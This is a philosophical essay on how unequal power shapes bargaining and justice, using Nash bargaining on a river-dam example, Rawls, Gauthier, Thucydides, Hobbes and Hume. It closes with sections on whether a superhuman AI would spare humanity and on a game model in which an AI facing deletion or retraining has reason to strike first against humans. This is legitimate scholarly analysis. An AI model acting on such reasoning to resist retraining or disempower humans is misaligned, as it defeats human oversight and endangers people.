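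Callicles admires strength, but Socrates points out that the crowd is physically stronger than he is. Callicles answers that he means the strength of better and cleverer people, and accepts that one such person ought to rule over ten thousand fools. Socrates wants a kind of knowledge that would entitle its owner to overrule every other skill in the city. He says he is content if the one person he is talking to agrees with him, and does not mind what everyone else thinks. Latour finds this strange, because politics consists of minding what everyone thinks. Socrates also complains that the assembly has too many people and too little time for him to teach them about such important matters. For Latour, any city has to decide under those conditions, and Athenians had developed arts of speaking, bargaining and spectacle to cope with them.

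Latour replaced the contest between Socrates and Callicles with a contest of three, in which the two men are on one side and the people are on the other. This answers part of Harman's charge by showing that rejecting an expert's truth need not mean siding with the strong man, since a great many ordinary people have an interest in resisting both. Latour also praised ostracism, the vote by which Athenians could banish a citizen who had become too powerful, as a sensible way to get rid of those who want to get rid of the people. This is one of the closest he came to naming a safeguard against a dominant member.

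Ostracism works, though, because ten thousand citizens can make one man leave. In Latour's version, the people's strength is still what protects them, and he wrote of "forces" throughout. If Callicles had been able to overpower the whole assembly, the vote would have expressed its opinion without constraining him. Latour's version also depends on a Callicles who barely appears in Plato's text. Since Plato wrote all the lines, Latour had to separate the "straw" Callicles, who gives in whenever Socrates needs him to, from a historical one who understood crowds, whom he pieced together from hints in a text he considered hostile.

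Socrates has had defenders too. *Rescuing the Gorgias*, a reply to Latour, argues that the Socratic project may still offer insight into the troubles of contemporary democracies. Gorgias's boast in the dialogue helps show why. He says he used rhetoric alone to persuade patients to accept treatment when their doctors could not. Latour admired this as a talent for bringing people to hard decisions. The same talent would have worked as well for the wrong medicine, and a city that had silenced Socrates would have had one fewer person to question the treatment.

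### The outside that nobody controls

According to Harman, Latour had concluded by 1999 that a political community needs some kind of transcendence, something beyond itself, to keep it from ignoring the world outside. In *Politics of Nature*, the scientists and moralists serve this purpose by bringing in what the collective has missed, and so does the right of the excluded to return. This is Latour's best answer to the charge of power politics, because believers in power politics think there is nothing beyond the struggle, while Latour thinks there is always more outside the collective than its members know.

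The answer is limited if the outside is only a source of surprises. A drought will upset a fair settlement on the river as readily as an unfair one, so its arrival is no evidence of which deserved to last. A powerful operator that took Latour's lesson to heart would become humbler and more careful, but no less powerful. It would put salt meters in the estuary, hire people to think about what might go wrong and avoid boasting about its forecasts. It would listen closely to anyone whose trouble might one day become its own. But it would have no new reason to listen to those who could never hurt it, and the better it became at foreseeing surprises, the fewer people it would need to hear.

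The *Political Theory* reviewer noticed an ambiguity that makes this limit harder to see. Latour and Harman both want a politics organised around "objects", but an object can be a thing, such as a dress or an electron, or an issue, such as the safety of a drug. Things can surprise powerful people regardless of what those people want. Salt will move up a river whatever the operator's delegate thinks. But an issue needs people to raise it and a meeting willing to hear them, and a strong member can keep it off the agenda for years while the salt keeps rising.

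Still, Latour's later work offers a modest standard as well as surprises. The assembly must meet certain requirements before it closes a question, and the winner can fail to meet them. If the operator cuts the consultation short, the growers can say that the council decided wrongly without knowing how much water the oysters ought to have. Nobody committed to power politics could make that complaint, since a shortened hearing would be one more successful move. In this respect, the second step of Harman's argument no longer describes Latour.

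The remaining problem is enforcement, since the operator may admit that the hearing was unfair and open the gates anyway. Latour could reply that every constitution has this problem, since judges have no armies either. But a court can usually count on officials, police and a public that expects people to obey it. The assembly would have to win that sort of support for its procedure, against the member with the most to offer potential supporters. Harman's thought experiment about amoral doubles points to the other possibility, that the operator holds back because it thinks it should. That would protect the growers, but the protection would depend on the operator's conscience, which the assembly does not control.

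### War that turns back into talks

Martin Crowley, a scholar of French thought at Cambridge, made nearly the opposite complaint in 2021. He accepts Latour's view that people act only together with many other beings and things. But he objects that Latour cannot bring himself to think about conflict, even when Latour says there is a war on.

In *Facing Gaia*, which grew out of lectures he gave in Edinburgh in 2013, Latour described the conflict over climate as a war, borrowing the idea of the enemy from the right-wing German jurist Carl Schmitt. Schmitt's enemy is someone wholly foreign who threatens one's existence, in a conflict that no third party or shared rule can mediate. Latour argued that humans are at war with the earth's other inhabitants and also among themselves, with those who deny climate change fighting those who want to share the planet. Harman took Latour to mean that the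 sceptics would have to be defeated because nobody could persuade them. He reports that this "Green Schmittianism" alarmed readers who had hoped for a politics of limited, never quite settled issues.

Crowley thinks that they had little reason for alarm. Each time Latour declares war, he immediately asks the two sides to state what they will defend and whom they will sacrifice, so that they can compare positions and prepare for peace. At one point he remarks that being at war does not necessarily mean that anyone will fight. Crowley draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's distinction between antagonism, in which enemies have nothing in common, and agonism, in which adversaries disagree, perhaps bitterly, but share some ground. Latour announces antagonism but then describes agonism, because he gives the two sides a common language and a way to negotiate.

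Crowley responds with cases in which the violence has already begun, sometimes in the negotiations themselves. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, delegates discussed limiting the average rise in global temperature to 2 degrees. For many African countries, that average meant a rise of about 3.5 degrees. The Sudanese diplomat Lumumba Di-Aping said that those countries had been asked to sign "a suicide pact". They had seats and could speak, which is more than the excluded in Latour's account usually have, but their losses were still treated as acceptable under the proposal.

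Other people never get to take part in the negotiation. In March 2011 a boat carrying 72 migrants left Tripoli for the Italian island of Lampedusa, ran out of fuel and drifted for two weeks. Its passengers had contact with other vessels in waters full of military ships and aircraft, but nobody came to their aid, and 63 of them died. The research agency Forensic Architecture later reconstructed the events and found that many actors together caused the harm, which could not be attributed to any one of them. A collective that has promised to notice signs of trouble would have found plenty here, but the people who received those signs and could have helped lost nothing by ignoring them.

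Crowley traces Latour's retreat to his dislike of any politics that justifies a sudden break by appeal to a higher principle. Latour associated such breaks with the Terror of the French Revolution and preferred patient tinkering. Many critics had also called his early language of battle macho. Better reasons for preferring talks are that opponents often need something from each other, and that a weak party that treats a stronger one as an enemy in Schmitt's sense encourages the stronger one to do the same.

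Harman worries that Latour leaves nothing but struggle, while Crowley worries that he ignores it. Both could be right, because Harman is talking about what decides a dispute and Crowley about what Latour advises people to do. The combination would be worse for the weaker members of an assembly than either fault alone, because strength would decide their disputes while Latour advised them to discuss more.

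Crowley's alternative is confrontation by alliances of people and things, and his best example comes from Timothy Mitchell's history of coal and oil. Between the late nineteenth and the mid-twentieth century, miners in Europe and North America won large concessions. They worked underground, where employers could not easily watch them organise, and the coal travelled along a few railway lines that a strike at one well-chosen point could block. The mines and railways were part of the miners' strength, much as Latour would say. But this kind of confrontation works only when the opponent depends on something the weaker side can interrupt, so it would fail against a dominant party. In Mitchell's account, oil gave companies far more control over supply and gave workers fewer places to stop it, although the workers' case for better terms was as good as before.

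## How strength shapes an agreement that everyone accepts

Bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from cooperating, can quantify a loss of leverage like the one workers suffered when oil replaced coal. In its models, the stronger party gets more even when nobody lies or breaks a rule and every party is free to refuse.

### Dividing what an agreement adds

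In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two people should expect from a negotiation that could benefit both. He assumed that they were highly rational, knew each other's preferences and were equally skilled at bargaining. He measured every possible agreement by how much each person would gain over the disagreement point, which is what each would get if they failed to agree.

Nash showed that choosing the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008) lists in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. First, the parties do not pass up an agreement that would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. Second, if their positions are identical, they do equally well. Third, the scale used to measure a party's satisfaction does not affect which agreement they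 choose. Fourth, if they would pick an agreement from a long list, they would also pick it from a shorter version of the list that still includes it.

The proof starts by choosing scales so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. No available agreement can then offer gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a larger product. All available agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set of options, in which a gain of 1 each is the only result that is both equal and free of waste. Removing the unavailable options from that set doesn't change the choice.

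Suppose the towns and the operator divide the river's 100 units of water under a new licence, without the biologists. A unit is worth the same to both, and they can also pay each other. If a court keeps the gates shut until they agree, both fallbacks are 0. They split the water evenly, because 50 × 50 gives a product of 2,500, while 60 × 40 gives only 2,400.

Now suppose the operator can run 60 units through its turbines without anyone's consent. The other 40 are useless to both sides unless they agree. The operator keeps the value of its 60 and the two sides split the remaining 40 equally, which leaves the towns with 20.

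The operator could also make disagreement worse for the towns. Suppose it can open the gates at harvest time and flood their fields, which would be as bad for them as losing 30 units of water. An agreement then adds 70 units, because it releases the 40 units and prevents the loss of 30. Each side gains 35, so the towns go from −30 to 5. If the operator would also lose 10 units in a flood, an agreement adds 80, each side gains 40, and the towns end up with 10.

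| Situation | Towns' fallback | Operator's fallback | Gain to share | Towns get | Operator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates shut until both agree | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Operator can use 60 alone | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Operator can also flood the fields | −30 | 60 | 70 | 5 | 95 |
| The flood would cost the operator 10 | −30 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 |

In every row, the operator gets 50 plus half the difference between its fallback and the towns'. A threat therefore helps the side making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. In the last row, the threat lowers the operator's own fallback, but the operator gets 90 units instead of 80. It doesn't flood the fields, because the towns prefer accepting 10 units to being flooded. This is threat advantage, the gain a party makes in an agreement because disagreement would hurt it less than the others.

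The towns have a veto throughout, but using it would only lead to the disagreement point, which is a flood in the last two rows.

### Whether a fairer formula would help

An arbitrator who disliked these results might look for a different formula. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced some of Nash's conditions in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Their rule divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could gain from any agreement the other would still accept. Another rule gives the parties equal gains.

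Neither rule would change the table. In the second row, each side could gain at most 40, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them 20 each. In the third, the operator could gain at most 70, by getting all the water plus a payment worth 30 from the towns to avoid the flood. The towns could also gain at most 70, by getting 40 units instead of a flood. All three rules divide the gain in half whenever the parties share a fixed total and can pay each other.

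The rules can differ when payments are impossible. In the third row, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would then give the towns about 14.5 units instead of 5, though the threat would still be worth making. Suppose instead that both fallbacks are 0 and the towns have no use for more than 50 units. A party with such modest needs does worse under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule than under Nash's. Nash's rule still gives the towns 50 units, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them 33 because the most they could gain is less than the most the operator could gain.

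In *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai found more generally that when two parties know the game and can pay each other, all the major solutions that let them choose their threats give the same result. They also split such a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. On the river, the cooperative part gives each side 50 units, and the competitive part moves water to the side that would suffer less from a breakdown. To give the towns more than 10, an arbitrator would have to change the fallbacks or stop using them as the starting point.

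None of these rules depends on how a party got its fallback, either, so the operator's 60 units count the same whether it paid for the dam or seized it. Kıbrıs notes that two negotiations with the same payoffs get the same solution, however else they differ, and that critics of the theory have objected to this.

### Fear, patience and commitment

Even when both sides have equal fallbacks, the side more averse to risk can get a worse deal. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country negotiating to join the European Union wants to keep a high tariff on European goods, and the Union wants a low one. When both are equally willing to take risks, Nash's rule puts the tariff halfway between their ideal points. If the candidate becomes more averse to risk, in a way Kıbrıs specifies, the tariff falls to a third of its maximum, because the candidate would concede more to avoid risking a breakdown. Towns that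 live from one harvest to the next would probably be in the same position, even if the court kept the gates shut for both sides.

Patience also affects how much each side gets. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a negotiation in which two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. The prize loses value to each party with every round of delay, and the fraction that remains after one round is that party's discount factor. Suppose the factor is 0.99 for the operator and 0.9 for the towns, so the water loses 1% of its value to the operator each round and 10% to the towns. If the operator makes the first offer, it gets (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) of the water, or about 92%. In this example, neither side gets any water while the talks continue, and neither has an outside source to fall back on.

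If the operator offers the towns 8.3 units, they accept because the most they could get by refusing is 9.2 units in the next round, which are worth 8.3 to them now. They cannot hold out for more because the operator would then refuse and take 91.7 units a round later, losing only 1% of their value to the delay. If the towns made the first offer, their share would rise to 9.2. If both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, the side making the first offer would get about 53 units and the other 47.

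The order of speaking matters much more if the talks have a fixed end. When neither party loses anything by waiting and only two offers are possible, whoever makes the last one can demand everything, because the other party gets nothing by refusing. A chair who decides when the meeting closes and speaks last can therefore be very powerful.

Economists often represent such advantages by giving the parties different weights in Nash's formula. In the weighted version Kıbrıs describes, each party's gain has an exponent that represents its bargaining power. As the time between rounds of Rubinstein's game shrinks, the result for these two parties approaches a weighted split of about 91 to 9. The weights could also represent skill, which Nash assumed to be equal, but that assumption would be hard to defend for a negotiation with a superhuman AI. In Rubinstein's model, the weights come from the parties'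 patience. To derive them from skill, someone would have to explain what the better negotiator does.

People sometimes refuse 8 units even when the alternative is nothing. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* had players with unequal discount factors play the game, and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. To fit the size of the players' departures from earlier agreements, the experimenters had to allow for a bias towards refusing unequal offers. A reputation for refusing insulting offers can therefore help a weak party, as long as the stronger party loses something when talks fail.

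A weak party can also commit itself in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing that limiting one's own future options can change what an opponent does. The towns might pass a bylaw that forbids their delegate to sign for less than 35 units. In the second row of the table, the operator would then do better to accept 65 units than to fall back on 60. But if the operator has already made its own commitment, by promising its customers the power from 75 units, the two commitments are incompatible. The operator then falls back on 60 units and the towns get none, so the towns have more to fear from such a clash.

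### Choosing the threats

Nash's original 1950 model covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, so it does not apply to the flood. His 1953 paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role.

In this version, each party first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The parties learn each other's threats and then make their demands. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats. The demands divide the gain over the disagreement point, which the threats determine. Both parties can foresee this, so each picks its threat for its effect on the final terms.

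The towns may have threats of their own. Suppose they can block the road to the dam, which would cost the operator 25 units and themselves 10. Combined with the flood threat in the table's last row, this lowers the operator's fallback to 25 and the towns' to −40. An agreement would now add 115 units, and half of that would bring the towns up to 17.5. They recover 7.5 units by making disagreement worse for everyone. If both sides are rational, neither carries out its threat, but each has to be ready to do so even though it would rather not.

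The model is weakest in assuming that the operator would carry out its threat. Once talks have failed, the operator would lose 10 units by flooding the fields and gain nothing, so the towns may doubt that it would do so. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that both parties are bound to their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave his solution a firmer foundation and extended the reasoning to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. They found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting. An operator that meets the towns every year may well flood the fields once to make its future threats believable.

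Preparing a threat can also waste resources even if nobody carries it out. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, by Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, studies parties who make irreversible investments in "guns", which may improve their threats but leave less to share. Suppose the operator has to spend 6 of the 100 units on larger gates before it can threaten a flood, and the fallbacks are then −30 for the towns and 50 for the operator. Of the remaining 94 units, the operator gets 87 and the towns get 7. Compared with the case in which the operator can use 60 units but cannot flood anyone, it gains 7 units and the towns lose 13. Anbarci and colleagues argued that norms against threats can have real effects, and on the river such a norm would at least save the 6 units spent on the gates.

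### Braithwaite's two musicians

Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a bargaining rule to predict what negotiators will do and using it to advise them, as an arbitrator would. An arbitrator who uses Nash's rule recommends an outcome that results from a difference in strength, and this recommendation, unlike a prediction, needs a moral defence.

In his 1954 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite, 1955), the philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed a way to arbitrate between two neighbours who disturb each other's music. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each would most like to play alone. But Luke would rather have silence than have both play at once, and Matthew has the opposite preference.

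If Luke and Matthew fail to agree and both play, Luke suffers his worst outcome and Matthew does not, so Matthew can tolerate a breakdown more easily. Braithwaite awarded Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 he gave to Luke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares three solutions to this game, including Nash's, and all three give Matthew the larger share.

Patrick Suppes (1958), in a review of the lecture, explained the arbitration, which builds on a scheme by the mathematician Howard Raiffa. The arbitrator first treats the dispute as a pure contest over relative advantage and works out how far ahead one side would come. The two musicians then cooperate to improve their results as much as possible while keeping that advantage the same. Both end up better off than they would in the contest, but the arbitrator determines who is ahead before they cooperate.

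Suppes admired Braithwaite for applying mathematics to a practical moral problem, but was less convinced by how he compared the two bachelors' satisfactions. Braithwaite assumed that each man would gain the same amount by switching from his cautious strategy to a particular alternative while the other stayed cautious. He defended this assumption with the geometry of a parabola. Suppes doubted that such an argument would persuade the bachelors when they were deciding whether to follow an arbitrator's advice.

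### Rawls and the veil of ignorance

In a footnote to *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), John Rawls objected to the starting point of Braithwaite's analysis. He changed the instruments in Braithwaite's example, making Matthew a jazz drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked. "Clearly something has gone wrong", Rawls wrote, and he thought the analysis lacked a morally acceptable status quo from which to begin.

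Rawls held that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He compared it to trial by combat, which also ranks competing claims by producing a winner. People accept principles of justice to avoid settling matters by force and cunning, so the ranking must depend on something other than a party's social position or capacity to intimidate. This is the outside standard that Harman could not find in the early Latour. By this standard, the towns' 5 units can be unjust even though the towns agreed to them.

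An agreement shaped by the parties' strength may still be just. The wages that unions and employers negotiate depend partly on what each side can threaten to do, and few people think that this alone makes every such wage unjust. Philosophers in the tradition from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier also hold that morality has to benefit everyone who accepts it. If so, it must offer strong parties at least what they could get without it, so their strength will affect its terms.

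Rawls could accept the wage bargain because he was concerned with the principles behind the rules of bargaining. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) cites a passage of *Justice as Fairness* in which Rawls wrote that a fair agreement on principles "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time. On this view, a union may threaten to strike, but past strikes and lockouts should not determine the principles behind the law on striking.

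Rawls's remedy was the *veil of ignorance*. He imagined people choosing the principles for their society without knowing their own class, talents, strength, generation or idea of a good life. They do know general facts about economics and psychology. They cannot bargain in the usual sense, because nobody can tell which principles would favor them. Someone who threatened to hold out for better terms would not know what to ask for, and neither would a group trying to form a coalition against the others.

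In the river example, the delegates would write the clause on what happens if talks fail before learning whether they spoke for the towns or the operator. They probably wouldn't allow either party to flood the other. They might also insist on some summer water for the towns, since any of them could turn out to be a farmer.

Rawls discusses one case in which the veil fails. The people behind it know that they are all alive at the same time, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations. Their choice cannot change whether earlier generations saved. Rawls had to add assumptions about their concern for descendants. The same difficulty could arise for any party the choosers know they cannot turn out to be. If they know that they are all human, for example, ignorance gives them no reason to protect the salmon for its own sake.

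The veil of ignorance also removes the need to negotiate. Rawls observed that since everyone behind the veil reasons alike, one person chosen at random could choose for all. Latour's assembly, by contrast, needs spokespersons who know whom they represent and raise problems that the others have not noticed. The river council could use the veil to test its rules, but it would still need the growers to show it the dead oysters.

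### Gauthier's limit on fallbacks

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to keep real bargaining and remove only the coercion. He let people bargain as themselves, with their own talents and aims, but adapted a condition from John Locke to limit the fallbacks they could rely on. Roughly, a fallback does not count if someone gained it by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence.

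The condition rules out the flood. The towns' fallback returns to 0 and the operator's to 60, so the towns get 20 units instead of 5. They are still 30 units short of an equal split because Gauthier let people keep advantages that they had not gained at others' expense.

However, the 60 units may not be such an advantage. If the river would have brought the towns 35 units every summer without the dam, an operator that leaves them nothing makes them worse off than they would be without it. With a fallback of 35 for the towns and 60 for the operator, only 5 units are left to share, and the towns get 37.5 in total. The dispute is then about how much water flowed before the dam was built and who had a claim to it, and the operator may own the best records of both.

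Gauthier also argued that the limit benefits the strong. He imagined masters who free their slaves in exchange for a promise to go on serving. Once the masters have given up the means of coercion, the former slaves have no good reason to keep the promise. He thought people willingly keep agreements only when force has not shaped the terms.

Gauthier's wider case for keeping agreements rests on *constrained maximisation*. A constrained maximiser does their part in a fair agreement if they expect the others to do theirs and everyone benefits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two such people get 2 each. If either of them breaks agreements whenever doing so benefits them, they get only 1 each, because the other person expects this and refuses to cooperate. Being trustworthy is therefore beneficial if people can recognise one another's dispositions, which Gauthier's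 critics doubt.

Both arguments are weaker when one party is dominant. The freed slaves could stop serving because the masters had put away their whips, but an operator that keeps its floodgates does not depend on the towns' goodwill. Refusing to cooperate with an untrustworthy party punishes it only if it loses something it cannot take by force, so a party that could take the 2 without anyone's cooperation would lose nothing.

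### Getting a dominant party to accept the rules

Suppose the towns propose that the council adopt Gauthier's limit before it discusses water. The rule needs the operator's signature, like any other decision. In the last row of the table, the operator can expect 90 units with the threat of a flood and 80 without it, so it would want 10 units in return for accepting the rule. Those 10 units are all the water the rule was supposed to save the towns, so they would be left with 10 units, as before.

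The towns can do a little better if the threat is expensive to prepare. If the operator has to spend 6 units on larger gates, it expects 87 with the threat and the towns expect 7. A ban agreed in advance saves the 6 units, and Nash's rule divides them equally, giving the towns 10 and the operator 90. The operator still profits from the threat, although it never prepared it.

Rawls's scheme meets the same obstacle later on. He assumed that the people behind the veil have a sense of justice, that everyone knows this, and that they will keep to whatever they choose. These assumptions are reasonable for working out what justice requires, but they give no reason to expect that the operator, once it learns that it owns the dam, will honour principles it would have chosen in ignorance. Its delegates may honour those principles if they have a sense of justice, but otherwise someone else has to compel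 them to.

Uncertainty about the future could give a self-interested operator a weaker version of the same motive. If its licence expires in five years and the towns may buy the dam, the operator might accept a ban on flooding today because it could soon own fields downstream. It would have much less reason to accept the ban with forty years left on the licence, and a party that expected to remain dominant permanently would have no such reason.

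## When the stronger party has no reason to bargain

An operator that expected to stay dominant would gain nothing by signing a limit on its own power. Writers since antiquity have generalised from cases like this and held that negotiation needs rough equality between the parties, and some have held that justice needs it too. These claims differ, because a strong party may owe the weak a great deal even if it has no selfish reason to give them anything. The most famous speakers on the subject treated the two claims as one.

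### The Athenians at Melos

The speakers are Athenian envoys in a history of Athens' war with Sparta by Thucydides, an exiled Athenian general. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers to Melos, an island colony of Sparta that had been neutral until the Athenians plundered its land. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys to negotiate.

The procedure for the talks was almost exemplary. The Athenian envoys proposed that neither side make a set speech. Instead, the Melian leaders would interrupt whenever they doubted something, and both sides would settle that point before going on. The Melians did not object, but remarked that the Athenians had brought an army and had come to judge their own case. They said they could expect war if they proved to be in the right and refused to submit, and slavery otherwise.

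The envoys then ruled out appeals to justice, saying that right is in question only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak ...". So the Melians argued from Athens' own interest. They said Athens should preserve the custom of appealing to fairness because it would need that custom if its empire fell, and that attacking one neutral city would turn all the others into enemies. The envoys answered that they feared their own subjects more than Sparta, and that these subjects would take a neutral Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness.

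Athens did have some reason to bargain. Its envoys admitted that they would gain by not destroying Melos, and offered to let the Melians keep their land in return for tribute. But the Melians could offer only to spare Athens a siege, so the terms were poor. The Melians refused, hoping for help from Sparta that never came. The following winter they surrendered. The Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 colonists to take over the island.

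The Melians' warning that Athens could fall was sound, since Athens surrendered to Sparta in 404 BC. But the warning could only have influenced a strong party that thought it might one day be weak.

### Why the strongest might still want peace

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that no individual is strong enough to feel secure. In chapter 13 he wrote that the weakest person "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought minds were even more equal than bodies, and wryly gave as evidence that everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, which is usually a sign that the shares are equal.

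At first this equality makes matters worse. Two people who want the same field can both hope to get it, so each has reason to strike first. But nobody, "how strong or wise soever he be", can count on living out a natural lifespan under these conditions, so everyone has reason to seek peace. They should give up as much liberty against others as they would want others to give up against them. Even the strongest accept these terms, because they are vulnerable when they sleep.

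The argument therefore depends on human beings' vulnerability to plots and alliances. A party that neither could endanger would have no such reason to give anything up, and Hobbes accepted this consequence. In chapter 31 he derived God's right to rule from irresistible power, and added that a man with such power would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion.

A dominant party may still have a reason to bargain, because it could win every open contest and remain vulnerable to sabotage. If one farmer with a cutting torch could jam a dam's gates, the dam's operator would have a reason to stay on good terms with farmers, at least until it hired enough guards to protect the gates.

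### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered parties who pose no danger. He held that people have rules about property and promises only because the rules are useful, and he tested this by imagining conditions in which the rules would be useless. People with unlimited supplies of everything would not bother to call anything their own. Survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will save them without asking whose it is.

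Hume then imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Humanity would oblige people to treat them gently, but justice would place no restraint on people's treatment of them. The creatures could have no property: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Hume thought people and such creatures would not form a society, because a society requires some degree of equality.

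On the republican account, these creatures would suffer domination however gently people treated them. Hume's examples suggest that the gentleness might not last. He wrote that Europeans' superiority had tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same position toward the native peoples of America, and that they had then thrown off the restraints of both justice and humanity. The stronger party had judged for itself that the others were too weak to be owed justice. In another of his examples, men in many nations kept women from owning property. Women could usually break up the men's alliance through charm and social skill, but this defense wouldn't work against a single dominant party, which has no alliance to break up.

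Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, treated Hume's argument as a case of *justice as mutual advantage*, the theory that justice consists of the terms self-interested people would find worth keeping with one another. Barry objected that people ordinarily think justice matters most where power is very unequal, which is where this theory has nothing to offer. If he is right, the theory fails to account for Hume's creatures, and the strong may owe them as much as they owe anyone.

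Peter Vanderschraaf defended the theory in *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011), arguing that it need not reserve the benefits of cooperation for those who contribute. People who depend on one another can adopt a convention of also helping those who can never repay them, and can stop cooperating with anyone who breaks it. The towns could protect the salmon this way by refusing to deal with an operator that harmed the fish. This would work only while the operator needed something from the towns.

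Both replies count against the Athenian envoys' view of justice, but neither gives a dominant party that doesn't care about justice a reason to behave well.

### What trade promises, and what it leaves out

Weak parties may be safe because they are useful to the strong. According to the law of comparative advantage, usually credited to David Ricardo, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In the essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this law with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch.

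If each country makes its own 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Each country ends up with the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Trade helps because the countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hotdog. A hotdog takes Freedonia as long to make as 2.25 buns, while it takes Sylvania only as long as 1.5. Both gain at any price between those figures, and they settled on 2 buns per hotdog.

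The calculation assumes that Sylvania will survive and keep its land. Suppose the river towns farm a valley, and trade with them gains the operator 5 units of value a year. Clearing the valley and flooding it for a reservoir would gain the operator 50 units a year. Trading with the farmers is better for the operator than leaving them alone, which brings it nothing, but taking the valley is better still unless the seizure costs more than 45 units a year. The prospect of trading again next year doesn't change this, because the reservoir would also produce another 50 units.

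If the farmers own the valley and a court will enforce their title, they might even profit from the operator's interest. If the valley is worth 20 units a year to them, they could lease it to the operator for anything between 20 and 45, and both sides would be better off. So trade can make a weak party richer once something else has secured its property, but it doesn't secure that property.

Yudkowsky points out that Europeans did not always profit most by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the labour of the people living on it. Yudkowsky and *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* both discuss what happened to working horses after cars arrived. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was not always worth the cost of its hay.

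### Ants and sunlight

A common reply to people who hope advanced AI will trade with humans is that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, answered that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as clearing pipes, chasing off other insects and mending small cracks. She estimated that a colony of a million ants would eat about 2 kilograms of food a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for around $5 worth of sugar. People cannot get most of this work by force, because killing the ants would leave it undone.

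Grace thinks that humans fail to trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them. If people could promise a plate of honey in the garden to ants that left the house, both sides would gain. An AI system could talk to humans, so this obstacle to trade would not apply. But she also acknowledges a less comforting difference, that AI systems may eventually do everything humans can, whereas humans cannot do many of the things ants can.

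Her example of offering ants honey to leave a house shows that even an unskilled party has something to trade, since it can get out of the way. The Athenian envoys made a similar offer when they invited the Melians to submit before suffering the worst. Such a deal can save lives, but the weaker party still has to give way.

Yudkowsky argues that a superhuman AI would not leave humans the sunlight they need just because the amount is small, as some people expect. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks. Nor could someone sell him a cookie for $77, even if he would enjoy it that much, because he can buy cookies for less elsewhere. Similarly, humans could trade for their sunlight only if they could use it to produce more of what an AI wanted than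 the AI could. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

An AI that cared about people could easily keep them alive. Yudkowsky estimates that humanity needs 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts per person, which is a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People would then depend on something like what Hume called "gentle usage". The AI's concern for them would keep them safe, and their bargaining position would not help.

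### Contracts as a way out of war

In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026, first circulated in 2024), Salib and Goldstein make the most developed case for trade. They consider AI systems that plan strategically, have goals that conflict with human goals, and could win or lose a war against humanity. Under present law, such a system is property that its owner may delete or retrain at will, and the authorities would help. Threats of punishment cannot deter a system that already expects to be deleted or retrained, so it has a motive to strike first, which gives humans a motive to do the same.

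They model this as a game in which each side chooses either to ignore the other or to attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

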